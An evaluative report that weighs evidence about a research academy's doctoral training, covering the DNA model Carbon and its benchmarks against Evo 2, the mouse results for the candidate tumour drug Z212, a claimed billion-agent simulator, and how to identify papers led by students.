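Li told 张 that Carbon matches larger versions of Evo 2 and is 275 times as efficient. The efficiency figure refers to speed, measured in DNA letters processed per second. Hugging Face, the American company that co-developed Carbon, reports on its launch page, *The fastest open-source foundation model for DNA*, that the version of Carbon with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) is about 275 times as fast as the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion. The developers' technical description, in a copy hosted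 by the AI hosting company FriendliAI, gives the advantage as "over 150 times". The two figures probably come from different test conditions.

Much of Carbon's speed comes from reading DNA six letters at a time, which takes a sixth as many steps as reading single letters. Carbon also runs on standard software for serving language models quickly. *Tokenization with Character Resolution* (Li and von Werra, 2025) had already described the choice of unit as one of the most important choices in this kind of model.

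Six-letter units have a drawback because many harmful mutations change only one letter, and ordinary training counts a guess with five of the six letters right as wrong. After the first tenth of Carbon's main training, the developers therefore switched to a method that scores each of the six positions and gives partial credit for nearly correct guesses.

The developers' own tests support the claim that Carbon is about as good as the larger model, with one exception:

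| Test | Carbon, 3 billion parameters | Evo 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next 30 letters of DNA from animals, plants and similar organisms | 61.5% | 59.9% |
| Judging mutations in BRCA2, a gene linked to breast cancer | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| Finding a short planted sequence in about 98,000 letters | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| The same in about 196,000 letters | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The same in about 393,000 letters | 0.79 | 0.80 |

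Carbon is clearly worse at finding the planted sequence in the shortest text. The scores of 0.90 and 0.79 also depend on a technique that extends the model's range after training; without it, the score at 196,000 letters falls to 0.55. Carbon gets much worse beyond 393,000 letters, while Evo 2 can take in about a million. Hugging Face has released the model, the training code and the data pipeline, so other researchers can repeat all these tests.

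So Carbon is a good model, but we can learn little from it about doctoral training. 张 credits it to Li's team and Hugging Face. The technical description adds a third partner, a genetics institute at the University of Naples. Its citation lists ten authors, with Li second, and then "others", who could include students. About 70% of the data in the main part of the training is in the style of Li's earlier GENERator models, so Carbon also draws on work that began at a company. Carbon is better evidence that the academy can attract a strong researcher and provide enough computing power and time.

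张 describes only one learner's work on Carbon, that of Shi Zhenghang (侍正航), who is still at secondary school. Shi came through the academy's youth programme, which takes about 60 pupils. Li gave him a beginner's task, predicting how strongly certain stretches of DNA switch genes on, and he finished it in under a week. He then moved on to the part of the project that identifies genes in a sequence, and rewrote one module's algorithm. Li says the team tested his design and found it better than every existing one.

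This somewhat supports putting beginners straight onto a real project. But Shi is presumably an exceptional pupil, and only his mentor, Li, has assessed the work in public. Unfortunately, nobody described any comparable work that doctoral students did on Carbon.

The technical description also contains a little of the information about misuse that the reporters left out. The list of training data includes bacterial genomes but no separate set of viral ones, which probably makes Carbon less useful to someone trying to design a dangerous virus. The developers don't present this as a safety measure, and their limitations section warns about the privacy of genetic data but not about weapons. Anyone with the skill and computing power could train the open model further on viral genomes.

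### Z212 and other projects

Z212, a candidate drug meant to help the immune system attack tumours, comes from a team led by Yu Feng, a researcher at the institute. The Z stands for Zhongguancun and 212 for 12 February 2025, the day the team identified the drug's target. According to Deep News, AI agents did the analysis, proposed the target and ran the validation, and the work took six months instead of the usual year. Those times can only refer to the early search for a candidate, since a new drug normally takes a decade or more to reach patients.

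Z212 suppressed tumours in mice by 83.7%, which Deep News describes as better than mainstream products. The article doesn't give the type of cancer, the number of mice or the products in the comparison, and it cites no scientific paper. Without those details, the percentage is hard to interpret. Most cancer drugs that work in mice later fail in people, so even a very good result would leave Z212 a long way from use.

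Deep News doesn't mention any students on Yu's team. Some may have taken part, but for now Z212 counts as the work of the institute's staff.

The article also describes a social simulator with about a billion AI agents and "thousands of inferences per second". If each inference is one agent's decision, then at 5,000 inferences a second, the agents would need more than two days to make one decision each. Most of them must therefore be idle most of the time, or follow simpler rules that don't need the AI model. Such a simulator could still be useful, but "a billion agents" makes it sound more detailed than it can be.

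杜 and colleagues write that some of the projects on show in June had already moved from the laboratory into industry, but don't say which. Many others are too new to judge. There were just over 80 projects in February 2026, so about a third of those running in June may have been less than five months old when the reporters visited.

### Papers by doctoral students

Papers led by doctoral students would be much better evidence about the training than Carbon or Z212. The academy has enough students that there are probably quite a few. We have not identified any, but our only search was a narrow one for work on AI safety, so this is no sign that they are rare.

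The list of institutions on a paper is not enough to identify work by the programme's students. Wu and colleagues list both the academy and the University of Science and Technology of China, so their paper would come up in a search for joint work. But the first author, Wei Wu, lists only Alibaba Cloud and the university as affiliations. Li and one other author list the academy, and Li is on its staff. The author list doesn't distinguish students from staff.

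The papers most informative about the academy's training would have an academy student as first author and address a question the student took up after arriving. If a student brought the question from home, as Jia did with his physics research, a good paper may reflect the home university's training more than the academy's. Papers should appear well before most of the first cohort's theses, which are due from 2028. Applicants can ask a prospective supervisor at the academy for the latest student-led papers, and ask those students whose idea the topic was.
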